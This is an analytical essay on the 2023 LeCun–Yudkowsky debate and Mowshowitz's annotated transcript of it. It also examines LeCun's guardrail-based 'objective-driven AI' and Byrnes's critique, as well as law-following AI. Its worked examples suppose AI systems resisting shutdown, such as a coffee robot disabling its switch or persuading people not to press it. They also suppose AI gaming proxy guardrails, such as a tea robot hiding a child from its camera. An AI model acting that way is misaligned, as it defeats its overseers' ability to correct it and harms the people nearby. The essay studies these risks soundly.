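# The LeCun–Yudkowsky exchange on AI risk and Zvi Mowshowitz's annotated transcript

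## The exchange of April 2023 and the post that recorded it

In April 2023 Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Twitter about whether AI systems more capable than people would endanger humanity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their tweets that week, added a short, hostile commentary on LeCun's arguments, and published the result on his blog and on the discussion site LessWrong.

LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, and a professor at New York University. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for helping to develop deep learning, the technique behind almost all current AI.

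Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to build advanced AI safely. He had started the LessWrong community and was the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone.

Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a blog now mostly about AI, with a very long weekly news survey. He shares Yudkowsky's alarm, though he is more hopeful, and he already sided with Yudkowsky when he came to the exchange.

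The two men had known of each other for years. When LeCun headed Facebook's AI laboratory, a Reddit user asked him what he thought of Yudkowsky's work, and a LessWrong reader who saw the answer wished for a proper discussion between the two and a few other researchers. LeCun and Yudkowsky eventually argued in a series of tweets.

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future, so a world in which people survive under the rule of machines also counts as an existential catastrophe. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity want. Yudkowsky fears that somebody will build a superintelligence before anybody knows how to align it. A large language model is an AI system trained mainly to predict text, and ChatGPT and similar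 chatbots run on such models.

### The quarrel over a pause

OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then its strongest large language model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of more powerful models for six months. Its signatories included Bengio, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky wanted much more than six months, and had called for a halt to AI in an article for *TIME*. In a podcast interview released on 6 April, *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), the host spent four hours proposing reasons why AI might not kill everyone, and Yudkowsky explained why he thought they were wrong.

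LeCun publicly opposed the letter and explained why in a conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. Delaying research struck him as "a new wave of obscurantism". He argued that governments should regulate products that reach the public, as they do with drugs, cars and aeroplanes, but should leave research and development alone because it produces the knowledge that makes technology safer. He cited the printing press as a precedent. He said the Ottoman Empire stopped it to protect religious orthodoxy and political power, and became an intellectual backwater. Europe let it spread, which in his account led to two centuries of religious war but also to the Enlightenment.

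LeCun's distinction between research and products is harder to apply to the pause letter than he made it sound. In the same conversation, he said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development and no longer research. If so, a pause on training GPT-4's successors would mostly have restricted the kind of work he was willing to see regulated. He could answer that regulators should step in when a company releases a product, not while it is training one. But then he and the signatories disagree about when a dangerous system becomes dangerous, and the value of free inquiry does not settle that question.

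LeCun also thought the discussion was premature. He argued that GPT-4 had a very superficial understanding of the world because it had learned almost entirely from text. Such a system trains on about a trillion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day about 22,000 years. A teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, yet engineers still could not build a car that drove itself everywhere. He saw little point in discussing how to make a human-level machine safe until somebody had at least a blueprint for one with a chance of working, just as nobody could have designed seat belts before there were cars.

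Still, LeCun told Ng he had no doubt that within the next few decades machines would equal or surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. He and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that machines would overtake people, but disagreed about whether people could manage the result.

Ng's objections were more practical. He estimated that human-level AI was perhaps thirty to fifty years away and could not see what a six-month delay near the start would achieve. He doubted that competing laboratories and countries would slow down if asked, and he thought a law forcing them to would be worse.

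An audience member asked the two how to interpret Bengio's signature, given that LeCun, an equally eminent expert, was on the other side. LeCun attributed it to politics, saying that Bengio, an old friend, had slightly different political opinions and saw an intrinsic danger in companies controlling the technology for profit. He said some signatories feared a machine that would eliminate humanity soon after being switched on, but that few people believed this. Others had what he considered reasonable worries about systems that were toxic, unreliable or hard to control.

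At about the time of the Twitter exchange, LeCun made a similar claim on Facebook, telling the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that neither of his fellow laureates, Bengio and Hinton, believed AI would kill everyone with any significant probability. Aaronson replied with Bengio's own statement that no one could be absolutely certain such tools would never be used catastrophically, and with a recent video in which Hinton called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. Neither remark gives a probability, so LeCun's claim could be consistent with both on a generous reading of "significant". The claim looked much less plausible in early May, when Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers and agreed that an AI system might work out how to kill people. From then on, LeCun was the only one of the three laureates publicly dismissing the danger.

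### What the post contains

Mowshowitz called his post *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, followed by the names of the two men. He misspelled LeCun as "LeCunn" in the title, and several commenters repeated the mistake until another reader corrected them. He said he published the post because he had not seen anyone else preserve and format the discussion. At the end, he added that he would not have posted any of it if LeCun had not been chief AI scientist at Meta.

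The post begins with the transcript. Mowshowitz's commentary follows, under a heading in which he dismisses LeCun's position on corporate law as "Obvious Nonsense". A third part collects other recent statements by LeCun, and the post ends with a conclusion and what Mowshowitz called a precommitment.

In the main exchange, LeCun accused Yudkowsky of scaring people, including teenagers, about a danger that did not exist, and Yudkowsky pointed to the record of LeCun's employer, Meta, on teenage depression. LeCun held that corporate law already showed how society can keep superhuman entities in check. Yudkowsky questioned whether a corporation is superhuman in the relevant way, doubting that all of Meta's staff together could exceed the mathematician John von Neumann in every dimension of brilliance. Geoffrey Miller, another participant, suggested that humanity could eventually escape from any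 outcome short of extinction. LeCun's tweets from those days also touched on whether designers could simply build machines that have no wish to dominate, and on hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days to months, too fast for people to correct mistakes along the way. In another statement from around that time, LeCun tied scientists' learning to avoid false beliefs to doing a doctorate and surviving peer review.

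After the post appeared, Mowshowitz added an exchange between LeCun and Musk from the previous day and asked LessWrong's moderators to import the text again. He then added two more responses at the bottom: LeCun's to Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, and Yudkowsky's to LeCun. He said he would now be much more selective about further additions.

Mowshowitz originally attributed to LeCun the view that AI poses "zero threat" to humanity. A reader objected that the tweet Mowshowitz linked to neither made nor implied this claim. The reader understood LeCun to mean that the problem looked manageable in various ways and that people could reconsider later if things looked bleak. Mowshowitz answered that he had seen LeCun express the stronger view many times over several months, but he edited the line so that it would not distract from his main point.

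A similar sentence remains in the commentary, where Mowshowitz writes that LeCun "seems to literally be saying" that superintelligent beings will pose zero risk because we have corporate law. He puts the supposed statement in quotation marks, but the words are his own paraphrase. Readers using the post as a record need to distinguish the transcript from the commentary, because saying that a danger can be managed is a much weaker claim than saying there is none. The transcript has small flaws, as one expects in something compiled by hand (a reader noticed that one of LeCun's tweets appeared twice). I see no sign that Mowshowitz tampered with the tweets, though he chose what to add around the main exchange.

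### The promise, and LeCun's departure from Meta

Mowshowitz concluded that the conversation documented LeCun's positions well enough and that further coverage would not be productive. He committed to not covering LeCun again unless LeCun's views changed substantially or his actions became far more important. One reader thought this contradicted Mowshowitz's earlier statement that he would update the post if LeCun responded further. Mowshowitz explained that he would add whatever LeCun posted in the thread over the next few days, but would otherwise leave him alone unless "actual things" happened or LeCun's views changed. He admitted that he might slip and asked readers to call him out if he did.

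Mowshowitz broke the wording of his promise almost at once by adding LeCun's exchanges with Musk and Tegmark, since neither was with Yudkowsky. On a lenient reading the additions were allowed, because he put both in the existing post, and one reader had taken the promise to rule out only new posts centred on LeCun. The exceptions were loose in any case, since Mowshowitz himself would decide when LeCun's actions had become important enough to qualify.

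LeCun's views have not changed in the way the first exception required. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (May 2026), he still called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive" and complained that they were making some high school students depressed.

On 19 November 2025 LeCun told Meta's staff in a memo that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). He had been at Meta since 2013, and Meta planned to work with the new firm as a partner. He is executive chairman of the firm, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), and has kept his professorship at New York University, according to the biographical note to LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*. He put the headquarters in Paris and took no money from Silicon Valley venture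 capitalists, a choice he discussed in Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026).

Several commenters on Mowshowitz's post guessed that LeCun's salary explained his opinions, or at least that he wrote his tweets with Meta's personnel department in mind. He has since left Meta and says the same things about extinction, which counts against the guess but doesn't rule it out, because he still has a commercial interest in AI development going ahead. That interest is no longer in large language models. In April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience that these models are not the future of AI and that machines will need a new approach to reach human-like intelligence. AMI Labs exists to develop one.

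LeCun has ended up closer to Yudkowsky on one point than their tone in 2023 would suggest. In his interview with Unsupervised Learning, LeCun argued that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, partly because they cannot predict the consequences of their actions. Yudkowsky had explained in a long interview in April 2023 why such models make alignment harder. He concluded that people should stop, whereas LeCun concluded that they should build something else and expects the rest of the industry to recognise the shift by early 2027.

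## LeCun's case that AI can be made safe by design

LeCun's confidence rests on what he calls objective-driven AI, a kind of machine that nobody has yet built in full. It would predict the outcome of each possible plan, score the outcomes against objectives its builders had fixed, and carry out the plan with the best score, instead of imitating human text. If one of the objectives were to leave people unharmed, a harmful plan would score badly and the machine would choose another.

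LeCun's claim is strongest when it is about how the machine is built. Training a chatbot to be polite only makes politeness likely. But a machine that searches for the best-scoring plan every time it acts has to take every objective into account, even in situations nobody foresaw. Such a machine also has no motives beyond its objectives, so on LeCun's view a wish to rule over people can't arise as a by-product of intelligence. He called the idea that AI would inevitably want to take over preposterous: "They would have to be specifically designed to do so."

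### How the machine would choose

LeCun (2022) proposed the design ten months before the exchange, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The design is an architecture for machines that learn and plan more like animals. He said that almost all the ideas in it were old and that he was fitting them together.

At its centre is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the present state and a possible action:

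sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, as the machine represents it, aₜ is the action at that step, and Pred is the world model. Feeding each prediction back in with the next action gives a chain of predicted states, s₁ to sₙ, for a plan of n steps. The machine then adds up what those states cost:

F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ)

C(s) is the cost of being in state s, which LeCun describes as the machine's "discomfort", and F is the plan's total cost. A module called the actor proposes a plan and keeps adjusting it to lower F until it can't find a further improvement. The machine carries out only the first action or the first few, then observes the world again and makes a new plan. Control engineers have worked this way since the 1950s. In LeCun's version, the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function from experience.

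The cost itself is a weighted sum:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₘTCₘ(s)

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, which engineers hard-wire and later training cannot alter. The TC terms are trainable, and the machine uses them to forecast future intrinsic costs. The u's and v's are weights that another module, the configurator, sets to suit the task. LeCun wanted the intrinsic costs to be immutable so that the machine could not drift into bad behaviour. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* listed damage to the machine and violations of hard-coded limits among the things intrinsic costs would penalise. A guardrail is an intrinsic cost meant to rule out harmful plans. The 2022 paper mentions guardrails only in passing, but they became central to how LeCun talked about safety. By July 2023, in slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) was calling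 the same modules objective-driven AI.

### Two ways to carry a cup of tea

Suppose a household robot has to take a cup of hot tea from the kitchen to the living room while a toddler sits in the hallway. It can go through the dining room, which takes 60 seconds, or straight down the hallway, which takes 20 seconds but means tripping over the child and spilling the tea. The task cost is one point for every ten seconds. The guardrail cost, which has a weight of 100, is 1 if the plan scalds somebody and 0 if it doesn't.

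The dining room scores 6 + 100 × 0 = 6 and the hallway scores 2 + 100 × 1 = 102. The robot picks the lower score and goes through the dining room, even though no engineer wrote a rule about toddlers in hallways. LeCun is right that this is an advantage over a list of forbidden behaviours.

Engineers can't hard-wire "scalds somebody" as a guardrail, because a guardrail has to be a quantity that the machine can compute. Suppose they instead set the guardrail cost to 1 if the robot's camera will show a person within half a metre of the cup, and 0 otherwise. In the hallway plan, the robot happens to hold the tray in front of its camera, so the child never comes into view. The hallway plan's total cost is now 2 + 100 × 0 = 2, while the dining room plan's is still 6, so the robot takes the hallway.

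The world model may have predicted the scald correctly, but nothing in the objectives depends on that prediction. Raising the weight doesn't help, because the penalty is zero and stays zero at any weight. A better planner can make things worse, because the more plans it searches, the more likely it is to find one that satisfies the stand-in and still hurts the child. LeCun's guarantee therefore covers the objectives as the engineers wrote them, but not whether those objectives capture what the engineers meant.

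A guardrail that measures harm correctly can still fail if its weight is too low. With a weight of 3, the hallway in the original example would have a cost of 5, lower than the dining room's. A large enough reduction in other costs can outweigh any weighted guardrail. In the 2022 design, the intrinsic costs are immutable, but the configurator changes their weights from task to task. LeCun warned that adjusting the weights in complicated ways could make the machine's basic drives, including its guardrails, hard to control. He also called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal. Engineers could fix the guardrails' weights permanently or turn the guardrails into absolute limits, and LeCun's later statements lean towards absolute limits.

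LeCun's design also has a fast mode, based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking, in which a trained policy goes straight from perception to action without using the world model or the costs. Planning takes a lot of computation, and the machine can plan only one task at a time, so trained policies would presumably handle much of its routine. These policies imitate plans that the machine once made using the costs, but in an unfamiliar situation they offer about as much assurance as the chatbot's politeness.

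### What working planners have shown

Researchers have built parts of this design. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns from video, and its developers trained a version of it on less than 62 hours of robot footage to predict the results of a robot's actions. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, robot arms in two laboratories then used it to pick up and place objects, although the developers had collected no data from the robots there. The system planned actions to match an image of the desired result. So planning with a learned world model works, at least when a picture can show the whole objective. Avoiding harm is much harder to show in a picture than where to put a cup.

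*SafeDreamer* (2023) comes closer to a guardrail. Its planner simulates actions in a learned world model, adds up their safety cost separately from the task reward, and then balances the two. But the system estimates the safety cost with a cost model rather than applying a fixed rule that training can't remove.

The most telling result comes from *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), which examined a planner with ordinary task objectives. The planner reached 94% of its goals when they were 25 steps away but only 26% when they were 100 steps away. When the researchers kept the same world model but replaced the planner's objective with one that estimated how long a goal would take to reach, it reached 98% at both distances. The original objective had stopped tracking distance to the goal and had started ranking states in the wrong order. Much as in the tea example, the model contained the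 necessary information, but the planner's objective didn't use it.

LeCun could fairly count this as partial support, since the researchers found the fault and fixed it by writing a better objective. But another trained copy of the model, whose one-step predictions were about three and a half times less accurate, reached only 34% of goals with the new objective, compared with 70% using a cruder measure of position. The right objective depended on how good the world model was, which is a difficulty if engineers must set the objective in advance and never change it while the world model goes on learning. None of these experiments involved a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous, and a robot that misses its goal is easier to notice than one that has found a way around a guardrail.

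### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work, made the fullest criticism of the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepted that the architecture might lead to AI that is controllable and kind, but objected that LeCun's paper doesn't say what code in the intrinsic cost would make it so. The paper offers only a few phrases about what might go there.

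LeCun suggested hunger, pain and curiosity as possible drives, which worried Byrnes. A machine that avoids hunger, meaning a low battery, has a reason to make sure that people can never refuse to recharge it, and Byrnes argued that pain and curiosity create similar incentives. Removing the three drives would not be enough. Curiosity may be necessary for the machine to learn at all, and a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell also gives a machine reasons to gather resources and stay in operation. Alignment researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the way very different goals make the same intermediate steps worthwhile.

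LeCun also proposed social drives, such as finding human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Byrnes tried to guess how an engineer would build them. People might score video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy or whether somebody is praising the robot. Engineers would train a network to reproduce the scores, then freeze it and install it as an intrinsic cost. A machine could then score very highly by strapping people into beds on a heroin drip, where they would thank it all day. It might also find that certain odd textures in a video raise the score, and make videos of them to watch. The frozen network would receive inputs unlike any in its training, and the planner would be searching for exactly the inputs that the network misjudges.

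Byrnes admitted that he was guessing at what LeCun meant, so the heroin example refutes only one possible interpretation of the design. A LessWrong reader pointed out that the intrinsic cost would take the machine's representation of the world as input, not raw video. That could help if the representation already contains something like "this person is suffering". But the representation changes as the machine learns while the cost stays fixed, so a rule that once detected suffering might later detect something else. Another reader proposed updating the world model only between versions, slowly enough for people to keep up, but this would give up some of the learning that makes the design attractive.

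In the same discussion, Byrnes suggested that the problem was limited in size. He guessed that the part of the human brain that does this job could be written in hundreds of lines of pseudocode, perhaps a few thousand, though nobody knows what those lines are. He also granted that a machine with a separate world model and cost module gives engineers more to work with than a single undivided network, which supports LeCun's case.

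LeCun does not appear to have answered Byrnes. His usual reply, that such questions must wait for a blueprint, fits badly here because Byrnes was discussing a design that LeCun had published. A better defence would be that a vision paper only sketches everything, and that this one treated motives no worse than the rest. Byrnes anticipated this defence and thought it missed the point. He argued that if somebody proposed to engineer a new intelligent species, the question of whether it would care about people could not wait with the other details. He seems right to me about the order of work, at least for any version of the machine capable enough to do serious harm.

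LeCun made a similar point more recently in a debate with the physicist Adam Brown. According to The Decoder, he said he was convinced that machines would one day have a form of morality, and that its alignment would depend on how people define the goals and guardrails.

### Would somebody have to design a wish to dominate?

"Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," LeCun told the *Financial Times*, as quoted by Futurism. He argued that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, but they were neither. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings ambition with it. It has less force against instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with no desire for power might still seek it as a means to some other goal.

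LeCun had this argument with Stuart Russell in 2019, over whether a machine with a harmless goal would resist being switched off. Russell's best-known line on the subject, as Byrnes quotes it, is "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". In LeCun's own terms, suppose that a robot loses 10 points if it fails to bring the coffee, that there is a 5% chance somebody switches it off on the way, and that it loses 0.1 points for disabling the switch. Leaving the switch alone has an expected loss of 0.5 points, so the robot disables it, even though nobody designed it to value its own survival.

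LeCun replied that people able to build superintelligent machines would not be "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". The safeguards he had in mind included keeping machines to limited tasks, keeping them open to correction, and building specialised AI systems to police the others. In the example, engineers could add a penalty of 100 for touching the switch, and the robot would leave it alone. But it might still lock the door or talk people out of pressing the switch. Engineers would need a separate penalty for each of these, or a general one that covers them all, which nobody knows how to write. Both men agreed that safeguards were necessary, but they disagreed about whether engineers would have to be stupid to leave a gap in them or whether ordinary human limits would be enough.

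LeCun's 2022 paper makes his position harder to defend. Among the drives that engineers might build into a machine, it lists feeling good when influencing the state of the world and taking actions that have an observable impact. LeCun meant these to help the machine explore and learn, but a built-in reward for affecting the world is much closer to a desire for power than anything Russell's coffee robot needs.

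He has also defended the design with a joke, in a tweet reposted on LessWrong as *Yann LeCun: We only design machines that minimize costs*. He wrote that doomers fear machines that maximise utility, whereas engineers build machines that minimise costs, and costs have "a lower bound at zero". The idea is that a machine with nothing left to gain will stop. But minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative, and the LessWrong user who reposted the tweet replied that real costs seldom reach zero, because good outcomes compete for limited resources. Uncertainty also keeps costs above zero. If the cost is the chance that the coffee fails to arrive, some chance always remains, and another precaution can always reduce it slightly. A lower bound does limit how much the machine can gain, and could make a drastic plan not worthwhile if the other costs are right. However, the 2022 design lacks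 this bound, since LeCun allows pleasure to count as negative cost.

### Bengio and the machine without goals

At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, LeCun's old friend Bengio argued that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, like an idealised scientist, because goals might give them dangerous drives. LeCun answered, in a post reproduced by the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), that no system could do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, but said this was "precisely because they don't have any objectives" and only emulate the people who wrote their training text. He said his own machines "must", by construction, fulfil the goals people give them and "must" respect the guardrails.

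Developers train language models to predict text and then usually tune them with rewards for good answers, so it's an overstatement to say that the models have no objectives. LeCun's point still holds in a narrower sense, because a model doesn't check each plan against its training objectives when it acts. His other complaint, that these models cannot predict the results of their actions, matters most for agentic systems, meaning AI that acts on its own. He told an audience at Brown University in April that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". By then AMI Labs had raised over a billion dollars to build world models.

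Prediction protects against one kind of accident, in which a machine causes harm it failed to predict. But if the machine's cost function doesn't penalize a harm, the machine may cause it even after predicting it, and better predictions make such a machine more dangerous.

The two proposals are more alike than the dispute suggests. Without the intrinsic cost and the actor, LeCun's architecture would be a world model that only predicts, which is roughly what Bengio wants, and nobody would have to solve Byrnes's problem before turning it on. LeCun's objection is then practical, that people want machines that do things and somebody will eventually attach a goal to a good predictor. If so, that person will need a guardrail that measures the right thing, and Bengio's machine could at least help test one before anyone relies on it.

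## Yudkowsky's replies and Mowshowitz's verdict

LeCun responded to doubts that engineers could write good guardrails by pointing to the law. In *Yann LeCun*, a podcast interview with Lex Fridman some years before the exchange, he described a legal code as an objective function for people, which tells them what they may and may not do and sets the penalties for disobeying. He saw nothing new in designing objectives to serve the common good, because "we've been writing laws for millennia". Later in 2023, in a *TIME* interview also titled *Yann LeCun*, he said designing guardrails was easier than people claimed, since it was "somewhat similar to designing laws for people".

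Against Yudkowsky he applied the idea to corporations. The argument needs three premises:

1. A corporation can do things that no single person can, so superhuman entities already exist.
2. Law keeps corporations roughly in line with the common good.
3. AI systems more capable than people will be enough like corporations for the same method to work on them.

The first two have some merit. Nobody could design, build and sell an airliner alone, and a court can still make the company that does so pay for a crash.

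But law controls companies largely by making harm expensive, and that works only if somebody notices the harm. Suppose a factory saves $10 million by dumping waste in a river, the fine is $30 million, and inspectors catch half of all offenders. Dumping costs $15 million in fines on average, so a company that cares only about money will comply. If the company hides the waste so well that inspectors catch only one offender in five, the average drops to $6 million and dumping becomes profitable. The government could raise the fine above $50 million, but no fine deters a company that inspectors never catch. Fines therefore work only if the inspectors are roughly as clever as the people they inspect.

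### Does a company outthink a person?

Yudkowsky disputed the first premise. He granted that all of Meta's employees, armed with spears, could overrun a single defender with one spear, but argued that "humans really scale very poorly" when it comes to thinking, which is why he had compared Meta's staff with von Neumann. His example was the 1999 game between Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, and the rest of the world. Kasparov won, even though thousands of people voted on each move over the internet with advice from strong players.

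A thousand people choosing a chess move can play only one of their suggestions, so their move can be no better than the best suggestion, and they still have to recognise which one that is. A larger crowd helps when each member has some chance of finding the answer. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But even a million people will fail if none of them can solve the problem.

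One reader of Mowshowitz's post, who thought Yudkowsky had the better of the debate, objected that chess is a poor model of the economy because a chess player makes only one move per turn, while more workers can do more things at once. The reader argued that the output of an army, an electric car factory or a software company therefore grows roughly with the number of people in it, but acknowledged that some hard problems in mathematics and engineering have bottlenecks.

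So LeCun's first premise is true of building cars but doubtful for finding proofs. His argument depends on it holding for the second kind of task, because Yudkowsky worries about a machine that outwits its overseers. As another reader put it, a company can do some things many times faster than one person, but it can't find loopholes in corporate law many times faster. A tax department of 500 will find more loopholes than one lawyer, but the tax authority can also hire 500 people, and nobody on either side has ideas that no human could have. Corporate law is good evidence that people can control large organisations that think about as well as they do, but poor evidence about anything that thinks much better.

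Companies also consist of people. A reader imagined a corporation with a button that had a 50% chance of multiplying its revenue by ten and a 50% chance of destroying the Earth. Pressing it raises expected revenue fivefold, and the reader thought the corporation would press it before any new law could prevent it. Real directors would probably refuse, because pressing it could kill them and their children. That restraint comes from the directors rather than from corporate law, and a company run by AI systems might have nobody with the same reason to refuse. It also wouldn't have employees who could refuse an order or call a journalist.

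LeCun could reply that the inspectors will have AI too, since he had already proposed specialised systems to police other AIs. That would restore the balance in the river example, but people would have to trust the policing systems, so those would need to be aligned first.

### How well law has worked

Mowshowitz's main objection, which he credited to a commentator named Daniel Eth, was to the second premise. The East India Company, one of the first large corporations, raised armies and came to rule a large part of the world's population. One reader added that people developed corporate law slowly, through many bloody failures. The same reader accused oil companies of hiding what they knew about climate change. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post about LeCun's later talk at MIT, another critic made the same complaint about law in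 general, saying that people constantly break laws and that many governments write awful ones.

The example of the East India Company supports part of LeCun's case, because the British Crown did take over the company's territories in 1858. But this happened about a century after the company began conquering Bengal, and it was possible because the British state had remained stronger than the company throughout. People learned to govern corporations by surviving their mistakes, and the same slow method would work for AI only if people could recover from every early mistake.

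Mowshowitz's other objection was about whether a mistake could be final. He called Geoffrey Miller's hope of an eventual escape "Obvious Nonsense" too. He argued that people who lose control of the future to smarter entities that don't want them to flourish will not get it back, and that plucky humans win it back in stories because humans write the stories.

A reader offered rhesus macaques as a reason for hope. The reader argued that humans have dominated the world for millennia and could exterminate these monkeys, but have more important things to do. Macaques contain some useful atoms, but better sources exist, and they adapt well to places that humans have altered. The reader expected macaques to keep flourishing if humans died out, unless humans destroyed much of the biosphere in the process.

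Another reader went through the comparison line by line and argued that macaques are in danger after all, because humans might kill them by accident through a nuclear winter or runaway climate change. The reader wrote that AI systems would need humans at first, because there would be no self-sustaining robot economy. Later they would find better raw material in the soil, the oceans and the Moon, but once they had used those up, human bodies would become worth taking. The reader added that adaptability would not save an animal if someone dismantled its planet to build computers in orbit around the Sun.

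The last steps of that reply assume machines with enormous ambitions, and a machine with more modest ones might leave people alone indefinitely. Even so, Mowshowitz's question was about regaining control, and the macaques have survived without doing that. A future in which humans live on like macaques would count as an existential catastrophe. Mowshowitz had no precedent for his claim either, since no species has yet lost control to something smarter that it had built. His claim follows fairly directly from the assumption that the machines are much smarter and unfriendly, so most of the dispute is about that assumption.

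### Machines that obey the law

Lawyers and AI researchers have since developed a similar idea, which they call law-following AI, in far more detail than LeCun did in a few tweets. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Because people commit crimes with computers, such agents will be able to do things that would be crimes if a person did them. The paper proposes designing the agents to obey human law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want a government to verify that such agents will obey the law, even when somebody instructs them not to, before it entrusts its powers to them. The idea has gained supporters. O'Keefe, Winter and 30 colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, cautiously describe it as a "plausibly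 desirable form of AI technology".

Building an AI that aims to obey the law improves on the corporate law argument in one respect. A fine deters a company that wants to dump its waste but fears getting caught. An agent that truly aims to obey the law won't look for a place to hide the waste, however clever it is. But someone has to build an agent with that aim, which is itself an alignment problem. The law can help engineers decide what an agent should aim for, but it doesn't provide a method for giving an agent that aim.

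Help with the target is still useful. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues that earlier writers used law mainly to judge whether somebody had failed to align a system properly, and largely neglected its use as a guide to aligning one. Lawyers have spent centuries on problems closely related to alignment, and Boeglin wants AI developers to copy their solutions. This is probably the best version of LeCun's remark about millennia of lawmaking.

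But the law has gaps that matter more as machines improve. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when humans take them but harmful when a system takes them with superhuman intellect, speed or scale. A person may sit in a public square and remember who walks past, but a machine that did this in every square in the country would be running a surveillance state, perhaps without committing any offence. Many offences also depend on intent, which courts can't easily apply to software. AI systems may increasingly help make the law too, which would make obeying it a weaker limit on them. A very capable agent might also legally buy up companies, hire lobbyists and outcompete everyone until people had little say over their future.

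Mowshowitz wrote that one could put some hope in a rule of law that holds among AI systems as an equilibrium, meaning that each party keeps to it because it would be worse off breaking it alone. But he called it absurd to treat this hope as a reason not to worry, and the work on law-following AI doesn't support doing so either.

### Warnings that frighten people

LeCun also said that the warnings themselves did harm. He mentioned a student who had become depressed, and warned that Yudkowsky's scaremongering might get somebody killed. A critic recalled that when Fridman asked Yudkowsky for advice for high school students, Yudkowsky replied, "don't expect to live long".

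Yudkowsky replied that LeCun was a lead employee at Facebook and had contributed to a lot of teenage depression, if that was now an issue of "knockdown importance". Yudkowsky did not think LeCun's conduct could justify his own. The reply shows that LeCun applied his standard inconsistently, since he had not left Facebook over its effect on teenagers, but it does not show that the warnings were harmless.

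Readers argued over how much LeCun was to blame. One distinguished being responsible for something from having personally done it, but thought that a head of AI research ought to know what his company's recommendation system, its most important AI product, was doing to people. LeCun defended Meta in general terms to *TIME*, saying that there are "side effects you can't predict sometimes" and that people there were trying to do the right thing. That may well be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the corporate law argument, because Meta was the superhuman entity he knew best.

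LeCun compared the warnings to "scaremongering about an asteroid" that, in his view, didn't exist. If there is no asteroid, the fear does only harm, and LeCun is right to object to it. But astronomers who had found a real asteroid would frighten people just as badly, so the comparison works only for someone who already agrees with LeCun about the danger.

Distress can't settle that disagreement. Suppose someone puts the chance that the danger is real at 10%, and thinks there is an 80% chance of hearing about depressed students whether it is real or not. On hearing of one, they should revise their estimate to

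(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%

The 80% cancels out, as any other figure would. LeCun might say that imaginary dangers attract more lurid warnings, so distress is more likely when there is no danger. If the chance of distress is 80% for an imaginary danger and 60% for a real one, the estimated chance that the danger is real falls from 10% to about 8%, which is too small a drop to refute it.

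His point does support giving warnings carefully, and he has put it better elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, he said that nobody should dismiss a risk just because it causes fear, and that fear can focus people on finding solutions. He complained that prophecies of doom make people feel helpless, so they give up. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, reported hearing from people so sure that AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement. Members of a forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, described months of grief and trouble sleeping and eating. A critic of the movement selected these messages from a forum where worried people gather, so they show that such distress exists but not how common it is.

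On this count, Yudkowsky's advice to students was poor even if his forecast is correct, because it gave a sixteen-year-old no probability to weigh and nothing to do. One reader offered the odd consolation that even a 1% chance of living indefinitely would give today's teenagers a longer expected lifespan than any earlier generation. This is unlikely to comfort someone who expects to die at twenty-five, although the arithmetic is right, since a 1% chance of living ten thousand years adds a hundred years to the average.

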